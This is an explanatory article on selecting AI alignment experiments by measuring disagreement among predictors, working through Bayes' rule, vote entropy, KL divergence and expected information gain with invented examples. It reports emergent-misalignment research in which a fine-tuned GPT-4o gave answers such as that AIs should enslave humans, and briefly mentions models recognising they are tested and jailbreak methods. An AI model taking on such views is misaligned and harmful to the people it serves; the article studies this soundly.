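# Using disagreement among predictors to choose which alignment experiments to run

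## The problem of choosing among alignment experiments

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of what the field knows comes from alignment experiments, which test how an AI system's behaviour responds to training, oversight or circumstances. These experiments take computing power, money and working time, and researchers can think of far more of them than they can run. One proposed way to choose is to have several predictors forecast the result of each possible experiment, and then run the experiments on which the forecasts differ most. An experiment will probably teach researchers little if the forecasts all agree, but if they differ, at least one must be wrong, and the result will show which.

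### Two alignment experiments

Some alignment experiments vary what a model learns from. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own. They fine-tuned it, or trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 coding tasks. The answer to each task was code with a security vulnerability that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on its validation tasks, but its behavior also changed in ways unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers had not expected this effect, which they named emergent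 misalignment.

They then trained comparison models to find the cause. They trained one on secure code and another to stop refusing harmful requests. They trained a third on the same insecure code as before, except that the user now asked for vulnerabilities outright, for example for teaching. None of them showed similar misbehaviour, so the team suspected that the insecure code alone is not enough to cause it and that the assistant's apparent intent during training matters. Each comparison was itself an alignment experiment that somebody had to choose from among many others.

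Other experiments vary the supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how well a strong model can learn a task when its only teacher is a weaker model, which resembles people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Their score runs from 0, for a student no better than the weak teacher, to 1, for a student as good as one trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods in Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

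Nobody can safely test whether an advanced AI would do serious harm by giving it the chance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research must therefore measure proxies, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker and safer models, and that someone must then judge how far the results carry over to the advanced AI. Even when a well-chosen experiment settles what happens on the proxy, it can leave that judgement open.

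### Why most experiments go unrun

A candidate experiment is one that researchers could run and have described precisely enough for a predictor to forecast its outcome. Combining models, datasets and failure modes quickly produces many candidates. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset will increase a certain failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (flattering users by agreeing with them). The benchmark draws on 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, which allow 8,704 combinations. To find the answer to one benchmark question, researchers must fine-tune the model and then give it 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, which produces 4,000 responses for a single failure mode.

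These lists vary only three things, but an experimenter could also vary the amount of training data, the stage of training at which to test the model, or the form of the test. The form can affect the results. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in a code format.

The supply of people and money grows much more slowly than the list of possible experiments. Anthropic's team says it has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". The first round of the Alignment Project, a grant programme of the British government's AI Security Institute, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, roughly one in thirteen (UK AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 2026). A grant usually pays for many experiments, so this figure understates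 how many ideas for single experiments go untried. Automation helps with the shortage of staff, since an agent costs about $22 an hour according to Wen and colleagues. But agents also propose experiments, so cheap agents lengthen the list too.

Researchers have mostly chosen experiments by judgement, which has some value but varies considerably between researchers. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals. Before the researchers discussed their scores, they agreed on which of two proposals they preferred an estimated 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs on which researchers felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%. The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5,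 matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Bowkis and colleagues list steering research among the tasks on which people make systematic errors of judgement.

Emergent misalignment, for example, was discovered largely by luck, according to one of the researchers in *Finding emergent misalignment*. The insecure-code experiment had been sitting in a backlog of failed attempts and was "quite low-priority". It was meant to test whether a model trained to write insecure code could report that it was doing so. The researcher happened to ask the model how aligned it was with human values, noticed a strange answer, and followed it up with a colleague. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect is very weak, and the team would quite likely have missed it.

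### Forecasts, hypotheses and degrees of belief

A predictor is anything that assigns probabilities to an experiment's outcomes before anyone runs the experiment, such as a statistical model, a language model or a person. These probabilities are its probability forecast. For example, it might forecast a 70% chance that misalignment will appear and a 30% chance that it will not. If a predictor is well calibrated, events it forecasts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The committee is the set of predictors whose forecasts the experimenter compares.

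Good predictors of alignment experiments are hard to find. Chen and colleagues found that leading language models, when only asked for a probability, did little better than chance at predicting which training runs would produce a failure. A forecaster did clearly better when it used a language model to inspect the training data and a simple statistical formula to combine that assessment with past failure rates and the target model's behaviour before training.

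A hypothesis is a proposed account of how things work. The insecure-code result suggests at least two:

- *Content*: training on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned, whatever the reason for writing it.
- *Intent*: the model becomes misaligned because the examples show an assistant that slips vulnerabilities to an unsuspecting user.

A hypothesis can serve as a predictor once it is specific enough to assign probabilities to outcomes. An experimenter can also treat each predictor as a hypothesis that its forecasts are correct.

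Before the experiment, the experimenter gives each hypothesis a probability, called its prior. Afterwards each has a revised probability, its posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a hypothesis H and a result D,

P(H given D) = P(H) × P(D given H) ÷ P(D).

The posterior of each hypothesis is its prior times the probability of the observed result under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses so that the posteriors add up to one.

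Suppose an experimenter assigns a prior of 0.6 to *content* and 0.4 to *intent*. The candidate experiment is to train a model on insecure code that the user has openly asked for. If *content* is right, broad misalignment should still appear with a probability of, say, 0.8. If *intent* is right, the probability is only 0.1. These numbers are invented, but Betley and colleagues ran this experiment and found no comparable misalignment.

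| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of no misalignment | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Intent | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The products add up to 0.48, and dividing each by 0.48 gives the last column. After one experiment, the odds have moved from slightly favouring *content* to three to one for *intent*.

Another candidate experiment is to train a model on secure code. Both hypotheses make misalignment unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 0.05 under each. If no misalignment appears, Bayes' rule multiplies both priors by 0.95, and normalizing returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. The experimenter has paid for a training run without learning which hypothesis is more likely. The same is true if misalignment does appear, because both priors are then multiplied by 0.05. That result should make the experimenter suspect that both hypotheses are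 wrong, but the calculation can't show this because it only compares the two hypotheses with each other.

This is the reason for seeking out disagreement. A result can shift belief between two hypotheses only if they gave it different probabilities.

### The loop

The procedure repeats five steps.

1. *Propose candidates.* Researchers or a language model write down experiments that they could run, each with its possible outcomes.
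2. *Collect forecasts.* Every predictor on the committee gives a probability for each outcome of each candidate.
3. *Score disagreement.* A formula turns the spread of the forecasts on each candidate into a number. The usual choice estimates how much the result would reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is right.
4. *Run the chosen experiment.* In the simplest version this is the candidate with the highest score. An experimenter may also take cost into account.
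5. *Reweight the predictors.* By Bayes' rule, predictors that gave the actual result a high probability gain weight, and the others lose it.

The experimenter then returns to the first step, usually with new candidates that the last result suggested. The posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next. In the example, the second round would start with *intent* at 0.75, and experiments that separate two versions of *intent* (one that requires deliberate deception and one that also counts carelessness) might now score higher than another test against *content*.

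Versions of the loop differ mainly in the last step. A strict version discards every predictor that a result contradicts, which makes sense only if results are free of chance variation. A gentler version reweights the predictors, so one that gave the actual result a probability of 0.2 stays on the committee with less weight. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), a system for general scientific discovery, falls between these two. It draws candidate mechanisms from a language model, picks the experiment on which they disagree most, refits each mechanism to the enlarged data and filters out the unstable ones, until it has run a fixed number of experiments.

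### Where the idea comes from

The statistician D. V. Lindley introduced the measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He applied the mathematical theory of information, which Claude Shannon had developed for communication, to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. His measure starts from a prior, and it became a foundation of Bayesian experimental design, the practice of choosing experiments by how much their results are expected to improve a probability distribution over hypotheses. For decades the idea was rarely used in practice. The astronomer Loredo explains in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* (2004) that the calculation has to average over every hypothesis and all the data an experiment might yield, which researchers could do only for simple problems until computing methods improved.

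*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes a program that learns a yes-or-no rule from examples and can ask for the correct answer to any example it chooses. The method trains several learners, the committee, on the same data, finds an example that half of them class as positive and half as negative, asks for its answer, and trains the learners again. An even split means that the answer will rule out about half of the rules that still fit the data, so the method can use disagreement in place of a calculation that would otherwise be infeasible. "Query by committee" is now the general name for requesting data where committee members disagree most. The original analysis assumed that one of the available rules was exactly right and that the answers contained no errors, and neither assumption is safe for experiments on language models.

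Laboratories began using the loop in the 2000s. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that studied the functions of yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to discriminate among them, ran the experiments and revised the probabilities of the hypotheses. Its successor, Eve, brought active learning, which includes query by committee, to the early stages of drug discovery. Today's self-driving laboratories in chemistry and materials science follow Eve's design. King considers it a great advantage for such machines that nature does not try to mislead the experimenter. Alignment researchers cannot assume the same of the models they test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested.

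The proposal to use this method in AI safety is recent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a research plan for Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. It would hold a probability distribution over competing theories and suggest experiments likely to reduce the uncertainty among them. A trained generator would produce the suggestions, because there are too many possible experiments to list. Humans would run the experiments and give the system the resulting data. The plan covers science in general, and AI safety research is one of its stated uses.

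### Efficiency and error

Whether the loop is worth using in alignment research depends on how efficiently it turns disagreement into evidence and on when it misleads. It is efficient if a laboratory learns more from ten experiments chosen this way than from ten it would have run anyway.

*ATLAS* (2026), which describes a system for automated science that relies on committee disagreement, acknowledges that experiments picked at random sometimes do better than deliberately chosen ones, particularly when the truth is complex or the available models are too restrictive. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) argues that measuring disagreement works only if the models already differ in the region where the new phenomenon lies, and that otherwise it steers experiments away from that region.

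Emergent misalignment would have been a hard test of this method. It surprised the researchers who discovered it, and a committee assembled in 2024 might well have shared their expectations. If every member had given broad misalignment a probability near zero, the disagreement score would also have been near zero, and the insecure-code experiment would have stayed in the backlog.

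## Measuring disagreement as expected information gain

Ranking candidate experiments requires a formula that turns the committee's forecasts for each one into a number. Researchers use several formulas, and they don't always rank the same experiment first. The four example experiments below each test whether a certain training run will make a model misaligned, so the outcome is yes or no. The committee has four predictors, each with a weight of 0.25. The numbers are invented and show the probability each predictor gives to a yes.

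| Experiment | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Predictor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For A, every predictor gives even odds. For B, two are fairly confident of a yes and two of a no. For C, all four think a yes is very unlikely. Most researchers would have thought the same about emergent misalignment before anyone had seen it. For D, one predictor is confident of a yes and the other three give even odds.

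### Vote entropy

The simplest approach is to count each forecast as a vote for the likelier outcome and to measure how evenly the votes split. The measure is entropy. For an outcome that has probability p of being yes,

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

Entropy, measured in bits, is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.469 when p is 0.9, 0.141 when p is 0.02, and 0 when the outcome is certain. With more than two outcomes, each adds a term of the same form.

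Vote entropy uses the shares of the votes in place of the probabilities. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, used it to choose which English text people should label with parts of speech. In the example, B's votes split two against two, which gives a vote entropy of 1 bit, and C's are unanimous, which gives zero. A and D include forecasts of exactly 0.5, so their votes depend on how ties are counted. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan count only a forecast above one half as a vote for "heads" in a coin toss. Under the same rule for "yes", A's votes are unanimously no, and D has one yes and three noes, which gives 0.811 bits. If ties counted as yes, D's vote entropy would be zero.

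The same problem arises near ties. If the three undecided predictors in D moved from 0.49 to 0.51, vote entropy would fall from 0.811 to zero, although their forecasts had hardly changed. A committee whose members forecast 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 would have the same vote entropy as B.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan imagine a machine that tosses coins of different colours and charges the learner for each result. Four models estimate the chance of heads as 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55 for the blue coin, and 0.48, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 for the green coin. Vote entropy is 1 for blue and 0.81 for green, which favours buying a toss of the blue coin. This makes sense if the aim is to predict which side of each coin is more likely, since the models are evenly split about the blue coin. But if the aim is to find out which model is right, a toss of the green coin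 is expected to give about 17 times as much information, by the measure explained below.

Alignment researchers usually have the second aim. One hypothesis might predict that a failure will appear in 2% of training runs and another might predict 40%. Both would count as "no" votes, so vote entropy would be zero, even though the difference matters a great deal when deciding whether the training is safe.

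### Average divergence from the committee's mean

A measure that uses the forecasts themselves avoids this problem. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, names two main measures of disagreement. One is vote entropy, and the other is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the committee's mean forecast, which McCallum and Nigam proposed for text classification in 1998. The KL divergence of a forecast P from a forecast Q is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of

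P × log₂(P ÷ Q).

The divergence between two forecasts is zero when they are the same and grows as they differ more. To score an experiment, the experimenter averages the predictors' forecasts, measures each forecast's divergence from that average, and takes the mean of these divergences.

For D, the mean forecast is 0.6. The predictor at 0.9 has a divergence of 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.4), which is 0.326 bits. Each predictor at 0.5 has a divergence of 0.029 bits. The average of the four is 0.104 bits. For B, the mean is 0.5 and every predictor has a divergence of 0.531 bits, so the average is the same. For A and C, every forecast equals the mean, so the score is zero.

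The order of P and Q matters because KL divergence isn't symmetric. In *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains*, Steck and Jaakkola (2002) compared three ways of averaging it: from each predictor to the mean, from the mean to each predictor, and between every pair of predictors. All three measure how much the forecasts vary, but only the first equals the expected information gain. Steck and Jaakkola still preferred the pairwise average for problems with many variables, because the first average then requires a very large number of predictors. A handful is enough when the outcome is yes or no.

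### Expected information gain

Each predictor here stands for the hypothesis that its forecasts are correct. Entropy measures the uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. With four equally likely hypotheses, it is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to single out one of the four. An experiment's result changes the hypotheses' weights by Bayes' rule, and the new weights give a new entropy value. The expected information gain is the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy afterwards, where each possible result is weighted by its probability in the committee's mean forecast.

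Lindley derived expected information gain from Shannon's theory. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) call it the most commonly used objective in their field and typically the best-performing.

For D, a yes would change the weights to 0.375 for the predictor at 0.9 and 0.208 for each of the others, with an entropy of 1.945 bits. A no would change them to 0.0625 and 0.3125, with an entropy of 1.823 bits. The committee's mean forecast is 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no, so the average entropy afterwards is 1.896 bits, and the expected gain is 2 − 1.896 = 0.104 bits. This equals the average KL divergence.

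There is a shorter way to reach it:

expected information gain = entropy of the mean forecast − mean entropy of the forecasts.

The mean forecast for D is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The four individual forecasts have entropies of 0.469, 1, 1 and 1 bits, which average 0.867. The difference is again 0.104 bits.

The three calculations always agree. To see why, write w for a predictor's weight, p for the probability it gives to an outcome, and m for the committee's mean probability of that outcome, which is the sum of w × p over the predictors. The average KL divergence is then the sum, over all predictors and outcomes, of

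w × p × log₂(p ÷ m).

The logarithm splits into log₂ p − log₂ m. The log₂ p terms add up to minus the mean entropy of the forecasts. In the log₂ m terms, the products w × p add up to m for each outcome, which leaves the sum of −m × log₂ m, the entropy of the mean forecast. The average KL divergence therefore equals the entropy of the mean forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts.

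By Bayes' rule, a predictor's new weight is w × p ÷ m, so p ÷ m is the new weight divided by the old one, and log₂(p ÷ m) equals log₂(new weight) − log₂(old weight). The terms with the old weights add up to the entropy before the experiment, and the terms with the new weights add up to minus the average entropy after it. The total is therefore the expected drop in entropy about which hypothesis is right.

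Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the outcome and the hypothesis. It measures how much, on average, learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is the same in both directions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome from knowing the right model, which equals Lindley's measure, the reduction in uncertainty about the right model from seeing the outcome.

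The choice of direction matters in practice. MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) and other papers worked with uncertainty about a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that the entropy of the parameters is usually infeasible to compute when there are many of them, and that some models have infinitely many, whereas the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome can be calculated in one line. They named the outcome version Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it favours cases on which the possible models make confident but conflicting predictions. An experimenter who uses BALD can calculate the gain from the forecasts and the weights alone, without knowing how any predictor works.

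The weights need not be equal. In the earlier example about insecure code, the prior was 0.6 for *content* and 0.4 for *intent*, and they gave misalignment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 when the user asks for the vulnerabilities. The weighted mean forecast is 0.52, with an entropy of 0.999 bits, and the weighted mean of the two entropies is 0.621. Training on openly requested insecure code therefore has an expected gain of 0.378 bits. Training on secure code has a gain of zero, because both hypotheses gave 0.05. As Melville, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning for Probability Estimation using Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, note, the score is zero only when all the forecasts are identical. (Jensen-Shannon divergence is yet another name for the same quantity.)

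### Separating disagreement from noise

The following table gives both parts of the calculation, in bits, for the four experiments.

| Experiment | Mean forecast | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.867 | 0.104 |

Ranking by the entropy of the mean favors the experiments with the most uncertain results. A and B tie for first, D is close behind, and C is last. Ranking by expected gain keeps B first and D second, but A falls to the bottom with C.

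A and B have the same mean forecast, but their uncertainty comes from different sources. Suppose that the result of A depends on the random order of the training examples, that half of all such runs go wrong, and that all four predictors therefore give A a 50% chance of going wrong. Nobody can improve on that forecast, and the result will not be evidence for one predictor over another. For B, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which predictor to believe.

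Subtracting the mean entropy removes noise, the uncertainty that would remain if the experimenter knew which predictor was right. In B, noise accounts for 0.469 bits, since even a correct prediction of 0.9 leaves some doubt about a single run. The other 0.531 bits come from disagreement. Machine learning researchers call the noise aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this division as standard in active learning. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that for a high score, the averaged prediction must be uncertain while each model's own prediction is fairly certain.

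Ignoring the noise term can waste most of a budget. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which programs that looked only for the most uncertain outcome kept returning to the noisiest cases. They attribute this to using that rule, called maximum entropy sampling, outside the conditions it was designed for. According to Loredo, the rule requires the noise to be the same in every candidate experiment. In his simulated search for a planet's orbit, every measurement of the star's velocity had the same error of 8 metres per second. Subtracting the same noise from every candidate doesn't change their order, so he could choose to observe when the velocity was least certain. Yes-or-no experiments don't meet this condition, because a correct forecast of 0.5 leaves one bit of noise and a correct forecast of 0.02 leaves only 0.141 bits.

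C also scores zero. All four predictors are nearly sure of a no, and even a yes would leave their weights unchanged, as in the earlier secure-code example. C would get a positive score only if we added a catch-all hypothesis, which sets aside some probability for all four being wrong.

Some researchers doubt that mutual information is a good measure of what a model doesn't know. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats several objections from earlier work. One is that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. A large committee whose forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, representing complete ignorance, would score 0.279 bits, while a committee split evenly between certain yes and certain no would score a full bit. Another objection is that shifting all the forecasts by the same amount changes the score. Forecasts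 of 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0 are as far apart as forecasts of 0.55, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.45, but the first set scores 0.052 bits and the second 0.007. The paper therefore uses variance, which is the same for both sets.

These objections carry less weight when the purpose is to choose an experiment. The evenly spread committee may well reflect more ignorance, but a single yes or no would provide less information, because many of its members give both results a substantial probability. Similarly, a yes would rule out the two predictors at 0, whereas no single result could rule out a predictor at 0.45. Ruling out predictors at 0 is useful in alignment research, where people often want to know whether a rare failure is possible at all. A third objection in the same paper is more worrying. The paper cites evidence that existing estimates of the reducible part of uncertainty become nearly useless when outcomes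 are very noisy, as the outcomes of training runs often are.

### Reweighting after a result

B has the highest gain, so the experimenter runs it. Suppose that the answer is yes. Bayes' rule then changes the weights as follows.

| Predictor | Old weight | Forecast of yes | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
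| 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The entropy of the weights falls from 2 bits to 1.469, a drop of 0.531. A "no" would have produced mirror-image weights and the same drop, so the actual gain had to equal the expected gain. The two usually differ. In the insecure-code example, the expected gain was 0.378 bits, but Betley and colleagues found no comparable misalignment, a result that gives a gain of only 0.160 bits. Misalignment would have given 0.580.

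Every candidate needs a new score under the new weights. A and C stay at zero. D rises from 0.104 to 0.143 bits because predictor 1, the only one that differs from the others on D, now has nearly half the weight. Repeating B with a new random seed has an expected gain of 0.211 bits if the predictors' remaining doubt about B reflects variation between runs. If the experiments cost the same, repeating B is therefore the best choice. A second yes would lower the entropy by another 0.374 bits. A no would cancel the first result, returning all four weights to 0.25 and raising the entropy by 0.531 bits. So a result can increase uncertainty about the hypotheses, even though the expected gain is never negative.

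After a second yes, predictors 1 and 2 share nearly 99% of the weight. The expected information gain from a third run of B is now only 0.030 bits, because those two predictors agree about its result. They disagree about D, which has an expected gain of 0.147 bits, so the experimenter should switch to D.

But the experimenter might not care about telling predictors 1 and 2 apart. They could be two versions of the *intent* hypothesis that differ only in a technical detail, while predictors 3 and 4 are two versions of *content*. Houlsby and colleagues give a formula for this case, which amounts to averaging the forecasts within each group and then calculating the gain as if each group were a single predictor. D's gain then drops from 0.147 bits to less than 0.002, so a third run of B, still at 0.030, is the better choice. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes the related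 criticism of BALD that learning about a model's parameters may do little to improve the predictions its user needs. The experimenter therefore has to decide which differences between predictors matter before calculating any score.

### What the score assumes

The calculation assumes that one of the predictors is right. MacKay wrote in 1992 that all of his criteria depend on a correct set of hypotheses, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness". Steck and Jaakkola describe the assumption as common to all approaches to active learning. The formula relies on it in two places. First, the new weights always add up to one, so some predictor gains credit even when all of them are wrong. Second, the average over possible results uses the committee's own mean forecast, so if that forecast is wrong, the calculated gain differs from what the experimenter should expect. Rainforth and colleagues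 consider this dependence on the model arguably unavoidable, because the calculation concerns data that nobody has collected yet, and they recommend simpler rules of thumb where no accurate model is available. The later discussion of misspecification covers how badly a committee without the right hypothesis can misdirect experiments.

The weights also have to be sensible. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) uses simple averages for a finite set of forecasts, which gives every member the same weight. That is reasonable if the members are about equally credible and reached their forecasts separately. If predictors 2, 3 and 4 are instead copies of one language model under different names, they should share the weight of a single predictor. D's gain would then be 0.147 bits from the start, rather than the 0.104 bits found with equal weights.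 Poor predictors do more damage than duplicated ones. Ding, Martín-Guerrero and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning in Physics*, warn that a committee whose predictions are nearly random chooses no better than chance, and that a committee of wrong models may do worse.

Finally, the forecasts have to be calibrated. If the predictors in B were overconfident and forecast 0.99 and 0.01, the expected gain would rise from 0.531 bits to 0.919, and a yes would leave predictors 3 and 4 with a weight of 0.005 each. If one of them was right and the yes was a fluke, the experimenter would have nearly ruled out the right predictor after a single run. If the same predictors were too cautious and forecast 0.6 and 0.4, the gain would fall to 0.029 bits, and B would rank below D.

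Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee that the formula measures noise correctly, however. Imagine a hundred experiments like A, for which all four predictors forecast 0.5. Fifty would come out yes every time anyone ran them, and the other fifty would always come out no. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because half of the answers are yes. But there is no noise, only ignorance that all the predictors share, which the formula counts as noise. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) points out that, in general, the division into noise and disagreement depends only on the predictions. The paper proves that a stricter condition, higher-order calibration, is enough to make the estimated noise match the true noise on average over a group of cases.

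As a rough check, an experimenter can run an experiment like A several times with different random seeds. If the answers vary, the predictors were right to give even odds. If the answer is always the same, the predictors were missing something they could have learned, and the score of zero was too low.

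## Assembling predictors that are competent and different

The examples so far used invented forecasts, but an experimenter needs real ones. The predictors that supply them must be competent, so that a result helps show which of them to trust. They must also differ, because otherwise every candidate experiment scores zero.

The more accurate two predictors are, the less they can disagree. If each answers 77% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, they can disagree on at most 46% of the questions, which happens if they are never wrong on the same one. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 35%. Two predictors that guess at random disagree on about 50%. A committee that disagrees a lot may therefore just be bad at forecasting.

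### Ways to build a committee

The textbook method starts from a statistical model of how outcomes depend on features of the experiment, such as the share of harmful examples in the training data. Past results give a posterior distribution over the model's parameters, and each committee member is the model with parameters drawn at random from that posterior. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan built their committees this way. Disagreement among the members then measures the uncertainty that remains after past results, provided that the statistical model has the right form. The members can have equal weights because more probable parameter values are drawn more often.

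Neural networks usually have too many parameters for this. Researchers instead train the same network several times, from different random starting values or on different random subsets of the data. Where the trained networks disagree, the answer depends on those random choices, which suggests that the data didn't determine it. Agreement doesn't show that the data did determine the answer, because the networks share a design and a training procedure and may all learn the same rule even when several fit the data.

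In 2022, Lee, Yao and Finn proposed a way around this in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They train one network with several output heads, each of which makes its own predictions. Every head has to fit the labelled training data. The network also receives unlabelled examples from the conditions in which people will use it, and on these the training penalises mutual information between the heads' predictions, to make one head's answer reveal as little as possible about another's. Penalising agreement directly would work less well, because a head could then reverse the other's answers. Another term in the training objective keeps each head's overall proportion of yes and no answers close to an expected value. Researchers can then obtain labels for a few examples on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets them right.

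For alignment experiments, the labelled data would be finished experiments and the unlabelled data would be candidates. Suppose the code in every finished run with insecure code was also given to an unsuspecting user. One head could respond to the insecurity and another to the concealment, and both would fit those runs equally well. The penalty would train them to predict different results for a candidate such as insecure code that the user has openly requested, which is the comparison that separated *content* from *intent*. But because training creates this disagreement, its size is not evidence of how plausible each head is. One head may rely on a rule that no researcher would take seriously. The experimenter should treat the heads as a list of possible explanations and set their priors separately.

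Other committees, such as a set of language models from different developers, forecast from written descriptions of experiments. The models' disagreement may reflect differences in what they know or in how boldly they forecast. There is no posterior to weight them by, so the experimenter has to set the weights, preferably from each model's record on past experiments. The models have also learned from much of the same text, and a later section covers how much their errors overlap.

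Experimenters can also give copies of one model different evidence, such as different sets of papers or past results. If the copies disagree, their forecasts depend on what they have read. Giving every copy all of the evidence is an easy way to check whether an experiment is needed. If the copies then agree, the existing evidence was enough to resolve their disagreement.

An experiment can resolve only some disagreements among human experts. Baig and colleagues recorded researchers discussing the safety proposals in TASTE and classified the causes of their disagreements. Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, accounted for 23%. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. These researchers were judging proposals,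 so the shares might differ for forecasts of outcomes. Still, it seems wise for experts to check that they understand an experiment in the same way before anyone runs it to settle their disagreement.

### What near-random predictors do

Ding and colleagues' warning about committees with nearly random predictions follows from the formula. Suppose that two predictors each forecast 0.9 or 0.1 for every candidate, each according to its own coin toss. They will agree on about half of the candidates, which score zero, and disagree on the other half, which score 0.531 bits each. The rule picks from the half on which they disagree, but which candidates fall in that half depends only on the coin tosses, so the experimenter is in effect choosing at random.

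Reweighting the predictors doesn't help either. After the result, one has a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the calculated uncertainty falls by about half a bit. But the predictor with the higher weight is no more likely to be right about the next experiment.

A single guesser can also misdirect an otherwise competent committee. In the following example, predictors 1 and 2 are competent, predictor 3 guesses, and all three have equal weights.

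| Candidate | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.019 |
| F | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.479 |

The competent predictors differ only on E, but F scores far higher. If the experimenter runs F and gets the likely yes, they mainly learn that predictor 3 is unreliable, and its weight falls from 0.33 to 0.05. A few such results would remove its influence. But the experimenter could have learned the same thing with almost no work by testing all three predictors on finished experiments whose results they hadn't seen.

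Much of the expected gain for F comes from predictor 3's overconfidence. If predictor 3 had forecast 0.5 for F, reflecting its lack of knowledge, the expected gain would have been only 0.138 bits.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models can predict results in AI research. They took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to comply with requests it should refuse). The predictor is given descriptions of both methods and predicts which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Both methods in a pair come from the same paper, so they are more likely to have been tested under the same conditions. The test set has 1,585 human-checked pairs. In each pair, at least one method was published after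 June 2024, the training data cutoff of the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of the pairs, even with a tool that searched earlier papers. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, did about as well. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs raised its accuracy to 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so training on past results helped the stronger model much more.

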